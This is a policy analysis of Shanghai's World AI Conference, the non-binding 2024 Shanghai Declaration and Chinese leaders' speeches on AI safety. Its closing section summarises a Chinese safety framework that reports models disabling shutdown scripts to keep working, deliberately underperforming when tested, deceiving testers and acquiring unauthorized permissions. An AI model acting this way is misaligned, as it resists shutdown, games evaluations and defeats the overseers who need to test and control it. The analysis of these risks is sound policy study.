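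Several research bodies also use the event, the best known being the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that trains its own models and does safety research. The city groups it with the companies MiniMax, StepFun and SenseTime in what it calls a "1+3" system of open-source and commercial models. At the 2023 conference, SenseTime presented InternLM, a ChatGPT-style model it had developed with the laboratory and several universities (City News Service, *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland*, 2023). A year later, a contest for developers using InternLM was one of the conference's three main competitions. The event therefore brings the laboratory publicity and users, and gives the city a model to show next to those of private companies.

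Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is closer to the diplomacy. It was launched at the 2025 opening ceremony with a broad task covering capacity building, policy coordination and early work toward widely accepted global rules, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). But its work looks more like a think tank's. For its forum in July 2026, it published Yao, Jiang and colleagues' *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), a report on trends in AI governance since China's 2025 action plan. Thirteen people from the center wrote the report, eight of them research assistants.

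The center has some foreign connections. Nicholas Dirks, head of the New York Academy of Sciences, co-chairs its international advisory board and spoke to Chinese state television about the 2026 conference, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"China's Proposal" Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026) shows. Such a board gives the center advice and some standing abroad, but no authority to coordinate anyone's policy.

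The conference also has an academic arm, WAIC Academic, which the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao chairs. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026), it met on 18 July 2026 and accepted 57 of 282 papers after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. An acceptance rate of 20% is fairly strict, but the field's leading conferences receive many thousands of submissions, so for now WAIC Academic is mostly a bid for academic prestige.

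### How Wuzhen differs

China has another large technology conference with diplomatic aims, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. The Cyberspace Administration runs it. The notes to the Sinica podcast contrast it with the Shanghai conference, which they call "Shanghai's baby".

The Shanghai and Wuzhen conferences increasingly overlap. On 24 October 2024, less than four months after the Shanghai conference took its new title, the Wuzhen conference set up a committee on AI, its first permanent specialized branch. The Wuzhen conference's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, described the committee as an international platform for cooperation and exchange on AI, according to China Daily (2024). Chinese officials describe the Shanghai event in almost the same terms. Ren announced the committee in Beijing, while city officials present the plans for the Shanghai conference at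 yearly press briefings in Shanghai.

The Cyberspace Administration doesn't have to choose between Wuzhen and Shanghai. It has co-hosted the Shanghai conference since 2018 and chose it for the release of its 2026 initiative on AI agents. The two events differ in what their lead organizers need. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads Wuzhen, regulates online content and data, so it uses a conference mainly to promote China's views on how to govern the internet. Wuzhen also has far less local industry to advertise, while Shanghai has to fill its halls with exhibitors and bring buyers to meet them.

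### What the city's control changes

Shanghai's influence is easiest to see in the agenda, which serves local industry in a way that one set by a foreign ministry probably would not. The city's districts have their own venues and use them to promote their own industries. In 2023 the venue in Zhangjiang, a technology zone in the Pudong district, focused on developers and the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. Its planned program included 20 industry forums, a three-day job fair and nightly dinners. Shanghai Maritime University's *关于2023世界人工智能大会情况介绍* (2023) states that the contests there would help attract investment and talent.

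The city also has good reasons to stay open to foreigners, whatever the state of relations between governments. "Internationalization" and "marketization" were among the official guiding principles for 2023, and executives from Tesla, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were on that year's guest list. But the organizers count exhibitors from a local point of view. In 2025 they announced that more than half were international or from outside Shanghai, a figure that combines foreign companies with those from elsewhere in China.

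The interests of Shanghai and the central government could diverge, most obviously over open-weight models. Vice-mayor Chen Jie told China Daily that Shanghai would use its role as the seat of WAICO to promote open-source AI. At about the same time, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the central authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. If Beijing adopts such limits, Shanghai will have less to offer foreign visitors, and its AI companies could lose business abroad. There is no public sign of a quarrel over the conference, and one is unlikely to become public, since the party leadership appoints the city's leaders and Chen Jining sits on the Politburo.

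State ownership of startups is another possible conflict. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in AI startups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. Shanghai invests in such companies and also invites them to a fair where they look for foreign customers.

The Foreign Ministry can call the conference a success if many developing countries send delegations. Shanghai also needs investors, buyers and technology companies, and many of the foreign ones come from the US, Europe and Japan. If fewer Americans come, the city probably loses more than the ministry does.

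## What does the 2024 Shanghai Declaration say, and whom does it bind?

The Shanghai Declaration is a statement of about a thousand words on how the world should develop and govern AI. It legally binds nobody. No state or company is known to have signed it, and it has no deadlines, reporting requirements or implementing body. But its five parts give a good indication of what China wanted other countries to accept in July 2024.

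Almost every sentence in the English text from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office starts with "we", but the text never defines who "we" are. The contract-like phrase "we agree" appears seven times, usually before a promise to "promote" or "strengthen" something. The text never uses "shall" or "must", the usual treaty words for duties. A government could accept the whole text and claim to comply by pointing to almost any AI program it already had.

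### Promoting AI development

The first part is the longest, at about a third of the text. It starts with an agreement to promote research in fields from healthcare to agriculture, and a promise to "closely watch and mitigate" the effects of AI on jobs. The declaration does not explain how anyone would do that.

The second paragraph is more political. It promises to set up platforms for technology transfer, to promote the "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and to "avoid technical barriers". It names no country, but the barriers China complains about most are US export controls on chips. A Xinhua commentary on the conference quoted this passage shortly after condemning the "small yard, high fence" approach, an American phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies. The promise to avoid barriers is in effect a complaint, because it would mean little unless the US government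 acted. It is hard to see how the declaration's "we" could include that government.

On data, the drafters agree to four things:

- to protect the development of high-quality data with strong data security
- to promote the "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law"
- to oppose "discriminatory and exclusive data training"
- to work together on good datasets

The phrase "in accordance with the law" greatly limits the word "free", because each country can restrict by law which data may leave. China also has such laws. "Discriminatory and exclusive data training" is unclear, and could refer to biased datasets or to datasets that developers in some countries may not use.

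The declaration's passage on industry, which says cooperation should start with manufacturing, logistics and mining, is more specific than anything it says about safety. On the day the declaration was released, the UN agency UNIDO also launched a center for manufacturing in Shanghai. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reported the declaration and the center together and cited official sources who called them signs of the city's efforts to become "a highland of AI". City officials apparently saw the declaration partly as advertising for Shanghai.

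The declaration never uses the term "open source". Its closest wording is "advocate the spirit of openness and shared benefit". The Chinese for "shared benefit" is *gongxiang* (共享), which can also mean simply "sharing", and TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) translated it that way. The rest of the sentence is about exchanges of research resources and doesn't mention model weights, though "openness and sharing" sounds more like a promise to publish models. The conference's 2025 action plan was more explicit and included a compliance system for open source and safety guidelines for open-source communities, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

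The last two paragraphs of the first part address "all countries". The Shanghai Declaration calls upon them to keep AI "people-centred" and to give every country equal rights, opportunities and rules. It encourages countries to make AI laws that fit their own national conditions. It also calls for respect for the laws, social system, religion and values of the country that receives an AI product.

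TechNode's version of this passage is addressed to companies, while the official English version does not specify an addressee. The passage makes little legal difference, since companies have to obey local law anyway, but it could be politically useful to a government that wants to restrict a foreign chatbot because of its answers. China had made the same point more bluntly nine months earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese text of the Initiative calls on suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and accept their legal jurisdiction, and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs.

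### Maintaining AI safety

The second part begins, "We attach great importance to AI safety, especially to data security and privacy protection." The move from safety to data security is natural in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and data security is one kind of *anquan*. The translators generally used "safety" for AI as a whole and "security" for data, networks and computer systems.

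The declaration's English version differs in wording from China's earlier English texts. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", while the headings of the declaration's first two parts use "development" and "safety" for the same pair. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), published a week after the declaration, still used "development and security". The Chinese word is *anquan* in both official documents, but someone who read only the English versions might conclude that China had moved from security toward safety within nine months.

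The declaration's agreement on data protection covers writing rules and making countries' policies work together ("interoperability"). This would help companies that operate in several countries. But the declaration sets no common standard that national laws would have to meet.

The passage on regulation and testing matters most for frontier AI. The Shanghai Declaration recognizes the need for more regulation and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, presumably so that someone can later work out what a system did and who is responsible. It encourages countries, "in light of their national conditions," to write laws, set up ethics reviews and create a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. It also says industry should add "self-discipline norms" that are quicker to update.

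"Encourage" is a weak verb, and "in light of their national conditions" weakens it further. The declaration does not specify who sets the risk levels, which tests a model has to pass, or whether a developer must hold back a model that fails. In the third part, countries also agree to share policies and practices on testing and certification with international organizations and professional institutes. They could do this at a workshop without giving anyone access to a model. The 2025 plan went further here too, with shared platforms for safety tests and mutual recognition of the results, as Concordia AI reported.

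The Shanghai Declaration devotes half a sentence to human control. It promises to use AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". Read strictly, this only means that people should stay in charge of the AI tools they use for governance. The introduction and the third part also mention "controllability", without defining it.

The passage is weaker than China's position at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when its representative called for AI to remain under human control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The day after the declaration came out, the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin and the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen, both named loss of control as a danger at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai. Its omission from the declaration therefore looks deliberate. The drafters may have wanted a text that developing countries could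 easily support, since many of those governments care more about access to AI than about loss of control.

The Shanghai Declaration uses stronger verbs when it addresses misuse. It resolves to improve cybersecurity and decides "to jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation. It also promises to "work together" to keep AI from terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and to fight the theft of personal information.

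Governments disagree about who is an extremist and what counts as disinformation. The Declaration says the fight against disinformation should respect "international and domestic legal frameworks", so each state would keep its own definition, and it is unclear what they would do jointly. The Declaration does not mention the risk that AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It also omits military AI, although the Initiative had urged all countries, and major powers in particular, to be prudent and responsible with it.

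The second part closes with an agreement to promote ethical guidelines "with broad international consensus".

### Governance, the public and quality of life

The third part gives the least detail relative to its ambition. In a single sentence, the Shanghai Declaration advocates a global mechanism for governing AI, supports the UN as the "main channel", welcomes cooperation between rich and poor countries and among poor ones, and calls for more representation and voice for developing countries.

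The term "main channel" leaves room for bodies other than the UN, and China founded one, WAICO, two years later. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. China can therefore argue that WAICO is consistent with the declaration, even if some governments see it as a rival to the UN's work.

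The declaration does not promise developing countries a number of seats on any body, a voting rule or money to send experts to meetings. Its call for more "voice" is general enough for anyone to endorse. A developing country could still use it to try to hold China to its words, for example when WAICO's members decide how to divide votes.

The third part also includes an agreement to strengthen "regulatory and accountability mechanisms", but doesn't specify who would be accountable to whom. The declaration says companies, research institutes and individuals should "play their due roles".

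The fourth part of the Shanghai Declaration, on public participation, promises to "establish mechanisms" such as public consultations and social surveys "to include the public in decision-making on AI". This is one of the few promises in the declaration that an outsider could check, at least by counting the consultations, but nothing obliges a government to follow the results. The rest of this part is about improving the public's knowledge of AI, digital skills and awareness of safety.

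The last part, on quality of life, is also brief. The drafters "will actively promote" AI for environmental protection, energy management and other kinds of sustainable development, and they "are committed to" using it in care for the elderly and in healthcare and education, which the first part also mentions. The wording is fairly strong, probably because hardly anyone objects to these aims.

### Did anyone sign it?

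The published English text of the declaration lists no signatories, though it reads like an agreement among governments and some writers have described it as one. Thome, for example, writes that "signatories agreed" to its five headings but doesn't name any. The phrase "we agree" most likely led Thome to assume that there were signatories.

Reports from July 2024 differ on who issued the declaration. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reported that the conference had adopted it, while another China Daily article that day said the city had released it. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) treated its positions as China's. An article from China's State Council (2024) said only that the declaration "was issued at the conference", without naming the issuer. Abroad, CDO Magazine's *All About Shanghai's Declaration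 on Global AI Governance* (2024) credited the Shanghai government and called the text both a "pledge" and an "agreement". The technology site New Atlas called it official guidelines.

"Adopted" is the most misleading of these words because it suggests that the participants voted. None of the reports describes a vote. Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, announced the declaration at the opening ceremony. More than 1,300 "influential figures" from over 50 countries attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). They included prize-winning scientists who had no authority to commit a government.

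Governments had an occasion to endorse the declaration at a ministerial meeting in 2024. Concordia AI describes the ministerial meeting at the 2025 conference as the second of its kind, after one in 2024, so the 2024 event was somewhat more of a government meeting than the Foreign Ministry's account of the opening suggests. But nobody has reported that ministers endorsed the declaration there, and China would have had good reason to publicize it if they had.

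The best evidence that governments had not signed the declaration is its closing paragraph, which looks forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists, industry and others. If governments had already signed, the declaration would not need to ask for their responses. CDO Magazine reported that Chen also expressed hope that governments and industry would respond.

The agreements signed at the 2024 conference were contracts. The city's report on the closing lists 24 industrial projects worth over 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion). China Daily mentioned these agreements and the "birth" of the declaration in the same sentence, which probably added to the confusion about whether the declaration was signed. Another possible source of confusion is the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement on AI safety from July 2025. Individuals signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,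 and it came from a separate dialogue among scientists.

The 2024 Shanghai Declaration imposes no duties on states or companies. States take on duties under an agreement like WAICO's by consenting to it, and the declaration gives them no way to consent. China can get other countries to sign an agreement when it wants to, as 29 countries did with the WAICO agreement in Shanghai in 2026, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration itself in 2023.

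The declaration has no legal force in China, but a Politburo member like Chen would not announce a text on foreign policy without Beijing's approval, and Thome cites a copy that the Foreign Ministry published on 4 July 2024. Foreign diplomats can therefore fairly quote it to Chinese officials as the Chinese government's position. They would have more trouble finding out which ministry is responsible for any given promise. The AI cooperation plan released at the 2026 conference is clearer about responsibility, because the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued it under their own names, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported.

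Nobody has said publicly who wrote the declaration. The English version names the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, which may only have published or translated the text. The Foreign Ministry had just become one of the conference's hosts, and much of the wording comes from the Initiative, so officials from the ministry and the city probably wrote the declaration together. There is no sign that foreign governments helped draft it.

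### Did its wording last?

Even a text without parties can matter if people keep using its language. Diplomats often start a new draft from an old one, and a phrase that nobody objected to the first time is easier to put into a treaty later. Scholars at Fudan University have made the most positive case for the declaration. Cai (2024) writes in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that it was developed to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. In an interview carried by the news site Huanqiu, Yao Xu, also at Fudan, told a Chinese newspaper that the declaration offered new ideas for governing AI and that people from all sectors had responded positively.

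"Implement" is too strong because the declaration has no way to implement anything. The claim about language is easier to test by following a few phrases from one text to the next.

The first is the requirement that AI have "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". It appears in the declaration's introduction and, almost word for word, near the start of the 2025 action plan as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The same four terms, in the same order, are also in the Chinese text of the Initiative from October 2023, so the plan's wording could have come from either the declaration or the Initiative.

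"People-centred" has a similar history. It appears in the Initiative and the declaration, and by 2026 it was also in the WAICO agreement. It is the most successful of these phrases because governments signed that agreement. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) traces the term to the Initiative and doesn't mention the declaration. The term is also so common in Chinese politics, and so hard to object to, that its survival is weak evidence of influence.

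The English text of the declaration does not contain the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a standard formula in Chinese diplomacy (*gongshang gongjian gongxiang*, 共商共建共享). The formula appears in the Initiative and in the WAICO agreement, which makes it a principle the organization follows. WAICO's drafters therefore must have taken it from a source other than the declaration, most likely the Initiative or general diplomatic usage.

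Chinese officials also credit the Initiative as a source of their policy. In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Ma says that Xi's Initiative outlined the "blueprint" for global AI governance. China also opened its 2025 submission to a UN commission with the Initiative. Among foreign guests, Guterres (2026) praised its launch before the Shanghai audience in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*.

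This is weaker evidence against the declaration than it looks. Xi personally proposed the Initiative, so a Chinese official choosing between the two will cite the Initiative first, and so will a polite guest. Officials might have consulted the declaration without mentioning it. Still, all three phrases were in use before July 2024, so they don't support the claim that the declaration fixed the language of later texts. At most, it helped keep two of them in use.

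The description of the UN as the "main channel" may be a better candidate. The title of a May 2026 article by two Chinese scholars in *Asia-Pacific Security and Maritime Affairs* puts that phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that specialists now treat it as a fixed term. But Chinese diplomats have long talked about the UN in this way on other subjects, so the declaration may only have applied an old phrase to AI.

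Foreign leaders have also endorsed texts that contain Chinese wording on AI. In September 2025 the heads of state of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, issued a statement on AI in Tianjin. It contains a commitment to "uphold a balance between development and security", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2025). This is much closer to the Initiative's "equal emphasis on development and security" than to anything in the declaration. The organization has no connection to the conference's host city apart from its name, and its members had to agree on the text.

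Less than two weeks after the declaration called for more regulation, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum (15–18 July 2024), a meeting that sets domestic goals for years ahead. The plenum made oversight systems for AI safety a national priority, Concordia AI reported. The declaration is very unlikely to have caused this decision, because the party prepares such decisions over many months. More likely, both reflected views that the leadership already held.

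The declaration's format has probably had more influence than its wording. Before 2024, forums and expert committees issued the conference's governance texts. Every year since, a general text on AI governance has come out in the name of the whole conference, with the action plan in 2025 and the Chair's Statement in 2026. The 2025 plan is more detailed than the declaration, especially on safety, but has the same weakness. Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry it out.

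## What do Chinese leaders' speeches there signal?

The speeches signal that China wants to present itself as the open and generous AI power. That message barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but the treatment of safety did. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made safety a separate point in his speech and publicly warned about loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time. Two months later, a standards committee under the Chinese internet regulator copied whole sentences from the speech into a safety framework, which also covers AI models that deceive their testers or refuse to shut down. The copying is fairly good evidence that officials took the speech seriously, but weaker evidence that the speech caused the framework, because the committee publishes a new version every year.

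### How the speeches work

Rank largely determines who can introduce a new policy line. In 2026 the Shanghai party secretary, Chen Jining, presided over the opening and gave welcome remarks, but left policy to Xi. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin followed Xi's position a day later. Even Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the country, cited Xi's 2018 letter in his 2024 speech and, in 2025, remarks Xi had made on a visit to Shanghai that April. Li could still announce a proposal for the government, as he did with WAICO. Xi, by contrast, quoted old proverbs and his own Global AI Governance Initiative.

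Other people then use the leader's phrases for their own purposes. Matt Sheehan (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that a link to Xi's words helps in everything from fights over regulation to big grant applications. This gives officials, companies and researchers a reason to pick the phrases that suit them. Within two weeks of the 2026 speech, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University had written about it for Beijing Review magazine. In Fudan's summary of the article, Jiang recommends open source and shared technology, and lists data security, network risks and the development gap as the problems to solve, but not loss of control.

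Guidance for officials can also expand on a short phrase from a party document. After the party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, told officials to emphasize prevention and minimize risks as far as possible, according to *AI Policy in China*.

All this makes exact wording valuable, so a published text is more useful than a summary. Officials can quote the text word for word, and readers can see what the speaker left out. If a summary omits something, readers can't tell whether the speaker or the drafter left it out.

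The summary of Xi's speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits the whole paragraph in which he mentioned loss of control, the phrase that has probably interested safety specialists most. But China also released the full speech in Chinese and English on the same day, and People's Daily printed the Chinese text the next morning.

China published only an official summary of Li's 2025 speech, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). Concordia AI's staff heard the speech in the hall, and the recap notes that it went deeper on some topics than the summary. The summary omits Li's warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and his complaints about the short supply of AI chips and limits on exchanges of talent, which appear in a news report in News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. An apparent difference between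 Li and Xi may therefore come only from comparing a summary with a full text.

### Li Qiang in 2024 and 2025

On 4 July 2024 Li made three suggestions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs:

- Countries should cooperate on innovation, through joint research, data flows across borders, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains.
- They should spread the benefits, by helping developing countries with capacity building and offering cheap AI services to small firms and the public. This would require an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment".
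- They should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, so that AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable".

The summary's closest reference to US export controls on chips is its mention of free trade in equipment. Safety appears only at the end, as the result of good coordination, and the summary includes no specific dangers.

Li's speech of 26 July 2025 had the same structure. He called AI a global public good and made three suggestions, which Geopolitechs (2025) translated from the official summary. The first was to make full use of existing AI, with China sharing its experience and products, especially with the Global South. The second was to do more research together. The third was to agree on a global framework and rules as soon as possible, and here Li proposed the new cooperation organization.

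Concordia AI found the main messages very similar to those of 2024, with few updates on safety. That is mostly right, but the 2025 summary contains two points that the 2024 one lacks. Li said that AI must remain a tool "harnessed and controlled by humans", in the English wording of Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). He also promised that China would promote open-source development and said it was willing to share its advances, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

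### Xi Jinping in 2026

Xi (2026) began *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where young scholars first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. Sheehan was a little surprised that Xi credited the United States in his first sentence, and doubts that he would have done so if US-China relations had been more openly hostile. Xi then asked four questions about living with AI, beginning with how to get along with "thinking machines", and made four points.

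Xi first addressed openness and growth. He argued that AI is moving into the physical world, so countries should encourage open source, upgrade their traditional industries and prepare for new ones.

The second was about safety. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph he opposed stretching the concept of national security.

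Xi's third point, that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations, had no equivalent in the summaries of Li's speeches. Sheehan thinks policymakers in Washington tend to ignore such language, although many small countries worry about this. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, doubts that China would apply the principle against its own interests. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting, for example, the language model Taiwan is building on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters.

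Xi's last point was global governance. He asked for a framework based on consensus "at an early date" and for help to the Global South, to avoid "new historical injustice". Sheehan connects this to China's own story that it missed the industrial revolution and then suffered for it at the hands of foreign powers. Xi then welcomed the founding of WAICO and promised training and other aid.

| Theme | Li, 2024 (summary) | Li, 2025 (summary and press reports) | Xi, 2026 (full text) |
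| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Joint research, data flows, trade in equipment | Wider use of existing AI, joint research | AI in the physical economy, upgrading of old industries |
| Safety | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" | Balance with development, human control | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, human control, loss of control |
| Openness | Non-discriminatory environment | Promise to share more open-source technology | Call to "encourage open source" |
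| United Nations | Only the resolution on capacity building | Not mentioned | "Important role" |
| Global South | Capacity building, cheap services | Shared experience and products, a new organization | Training and other aid, WAICO |
| Criticism of the US, never by name | Calls for free trade and stable supply chains | "Exclusive game", scarce chips | Overstretched national security, AI as a "solo performance" |

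Most rows show continuity. In his speech, Xi repeated almost unchanged Li's 2024 request to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards." Promises to the Global South became more specific, and criticism of the US moved from trade to its security policy, though that comparison is unreliable because the text of Li's speeches is missing.

Xi gave safety more prominence than Li had, making it his second point and returning to it at the end. Li had addressed it in the last of his three suggestions in both of his speeches.

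A day after the WAICO agreement was signed, Xi asked countries to recognize the UN's "important role", a fairly modest phrase compared with "main channel", which the Shanghai Declaration used. It would be easy to read too much into this, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres was speaking at the same ceremony and the Chinese wording is a bit warmer than the English, closer to "make real use of the UN's important role".

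English readers also get a slightly stronger message about safety than Chinese readers do. In the bilingual text from the Yunnan provincial foreign affairs office, Xi says in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), a stock phrase. In the official translation, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A few lines later, the translation uses "safe, secure and controllable", but the second Chinese adjective is *kekao* (可靠), which means "reliable". Xi was almost certainly using the same three adjectives as Li in 2024.

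### What does "control" mean?

"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is one of the oldest terms in Chinese AI policy, and it means very little by itself. Sheehan explains that officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over the technology. Explicit references to humans losing control appeared in the early 2020s, and the word now also comes up in discussions of industrial machinery. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, says it can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

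"Always under human control" is much clearer, but it isn't new. Sheehan believes it first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee that advised the science ministry. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included it two years later.

"Inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*, 内生和衍生风险) is a newer phrase. Sheehan traces its prominence to the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official guide to AI risks. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed models or bad training data. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society and the real world.

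Arcesati reads this phrase as a hint that Xi may worry about flaws in the design of models. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, translates the pair as "internal" and "external" risks and finds an overlap with Western concerns about misaligned systems and misuse. The phrase does overlap with those concerns, but it also covers a chatbot that invents facts, so it is too broad to show which risks Xi had in mind.

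The most interesting of these terms is "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). According to Arcesati, Xi had used it in January 2026 when discussing future technologies in general, but had not previously been known to apply it to AI. In the official English version, he asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese version is stronger. In it, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve these measures.

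Xi did not specify who might lose control of what. The most natural reading is some form of human loss of control over AI, which could mean anything from an agent that deletes the wrong files to a system that nobody can stop. Xi had asked for human control over AI earlier in the same speech, and he was talking about a risk that grows as AI improves. Sheehan warns that Chinese documents also use the term for industrial systems that go wrong, but that meaning fits Xi's sentence poorly because a faulty factory robot is dangerous however fast AI progresses.

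Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Sheehan calls this a "not too subtle dig at the US", and US export controls are the obvious target. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) also highlights the criticism. Xi objects to what other countries do in the name of their security, but China itself treats AI as a national security matter. Concordia AI reported that the party meeting of July 2024 put AI safety in the same category as cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Xi's own phrase "line of security" literally means "safety bottom line" (*anquan dixian*, 安全底线), and Sheehan notes that "bottom-line thinking" is a core theme of Chinese writing on national security.

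### How much did Xi change?

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" on safety. Lu argues that leaders used to mention safety only in passing or at the end of a speech, and that Xi had already given it more attention at a national science conference a few days before. Lu attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese models. Officials thought regulating applications was enough while the models lagged, but now that the models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

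The earlier speeches mostly support Lu, given where Li put safety in 2024 and 2025. Expert opinion in China had also been calmer before the speech. Months earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

Arcesati is more doubtful. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, and that Xi may have become more worried about unpredictable behavior. But she isn't convinced that Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, suggests to her a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment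 and power.

Lu's and Arcesati's views are compatible, since a leader can take safety more seriously and still mean something different by it. Triolo and Graylin disagree more sharply. Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and repeats a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me", while Graylin expects proposals focused on loss of control to win little support in China.

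The disagreement about open source concerns a single line. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds Xi's support for open source notable because many people expected China to retreat from it. Training is getting more expensive, which makes closed models more tempting for companies, and powerful open models are riskier to release. Schaefer concludes that China isn't ready to give up open source, but also expects more tests before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

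Sheehan thinks Xi only restated existing policy, since the 2023 Initiative had a very similar line. Sheehan would have expected a stronger endorsement of open models if the leadership were fully committed to them, because they are the best thing China has to offer other countries. Near the end of the speech, Xi quoted an old saying that wise people adapt to change, which Sheehan reads as a possible hint that the policy could change.

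The comparison with Li supports Sheehan's view. In 2025 Li promised that China would share more, while in 2026 Xi asked everyone to "encourage" open source. Li made the firmer commitment, though Xi has more authority. Chen, Hall and Baptista reported for Reuters that Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. In the Chinese, the opportunity is more likely the growth of AI as a whole, with open source as one of several things to encourage.

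Loke argues that all four of Xi's points involve openness, which includes sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as models. This reading is plausible, but it makes the commitment hard to test, because China could restrict some models and still claim to be following the speech.

### What China did next

The AI Safety Governance Framework offers the best test so far. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that its third edition came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the guiding principle is strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable. Xi opened his second point with these exact words.

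TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) itself copies much more of the leaders' language. The preface starts with a sentence from Xi's speech and promises to look for answers to his four questions. One principle repeats, almost word for word, his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and then his demand for human control. Another repeats Li's 2024 line about coordinating strategies, rules and standards. It also names WAICO as an authoritative platform for cooperation and doesn't mention the UN.

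TC260 gave "loss of control" a more definite meaning than Xi had. Its fifth principle is about preventing it, and the main example is AI agents whose behavior gets out of control. Among the inherent risks of models, the committee lists:

- safety training that fails to make a model absorb the rules
- acquiring permissions and resources without authorization
- deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions

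A box describes industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. According to the preface, AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. Loss of human control over AI appears among the secondary risks.

These are alignment risks, though they aren't labelled that way, and the remark about safety training does use the word "alignment" (*duiqi*, 对齐). The framework counts against Graylin's prediction, at least inside China, and supports Lu and Triolo. Arcesati's doubt was about the leaders themselves, and a technical committee can't settle what Xi personally meant, but the framework does show how the regulator's experts felt free to interpret his words.

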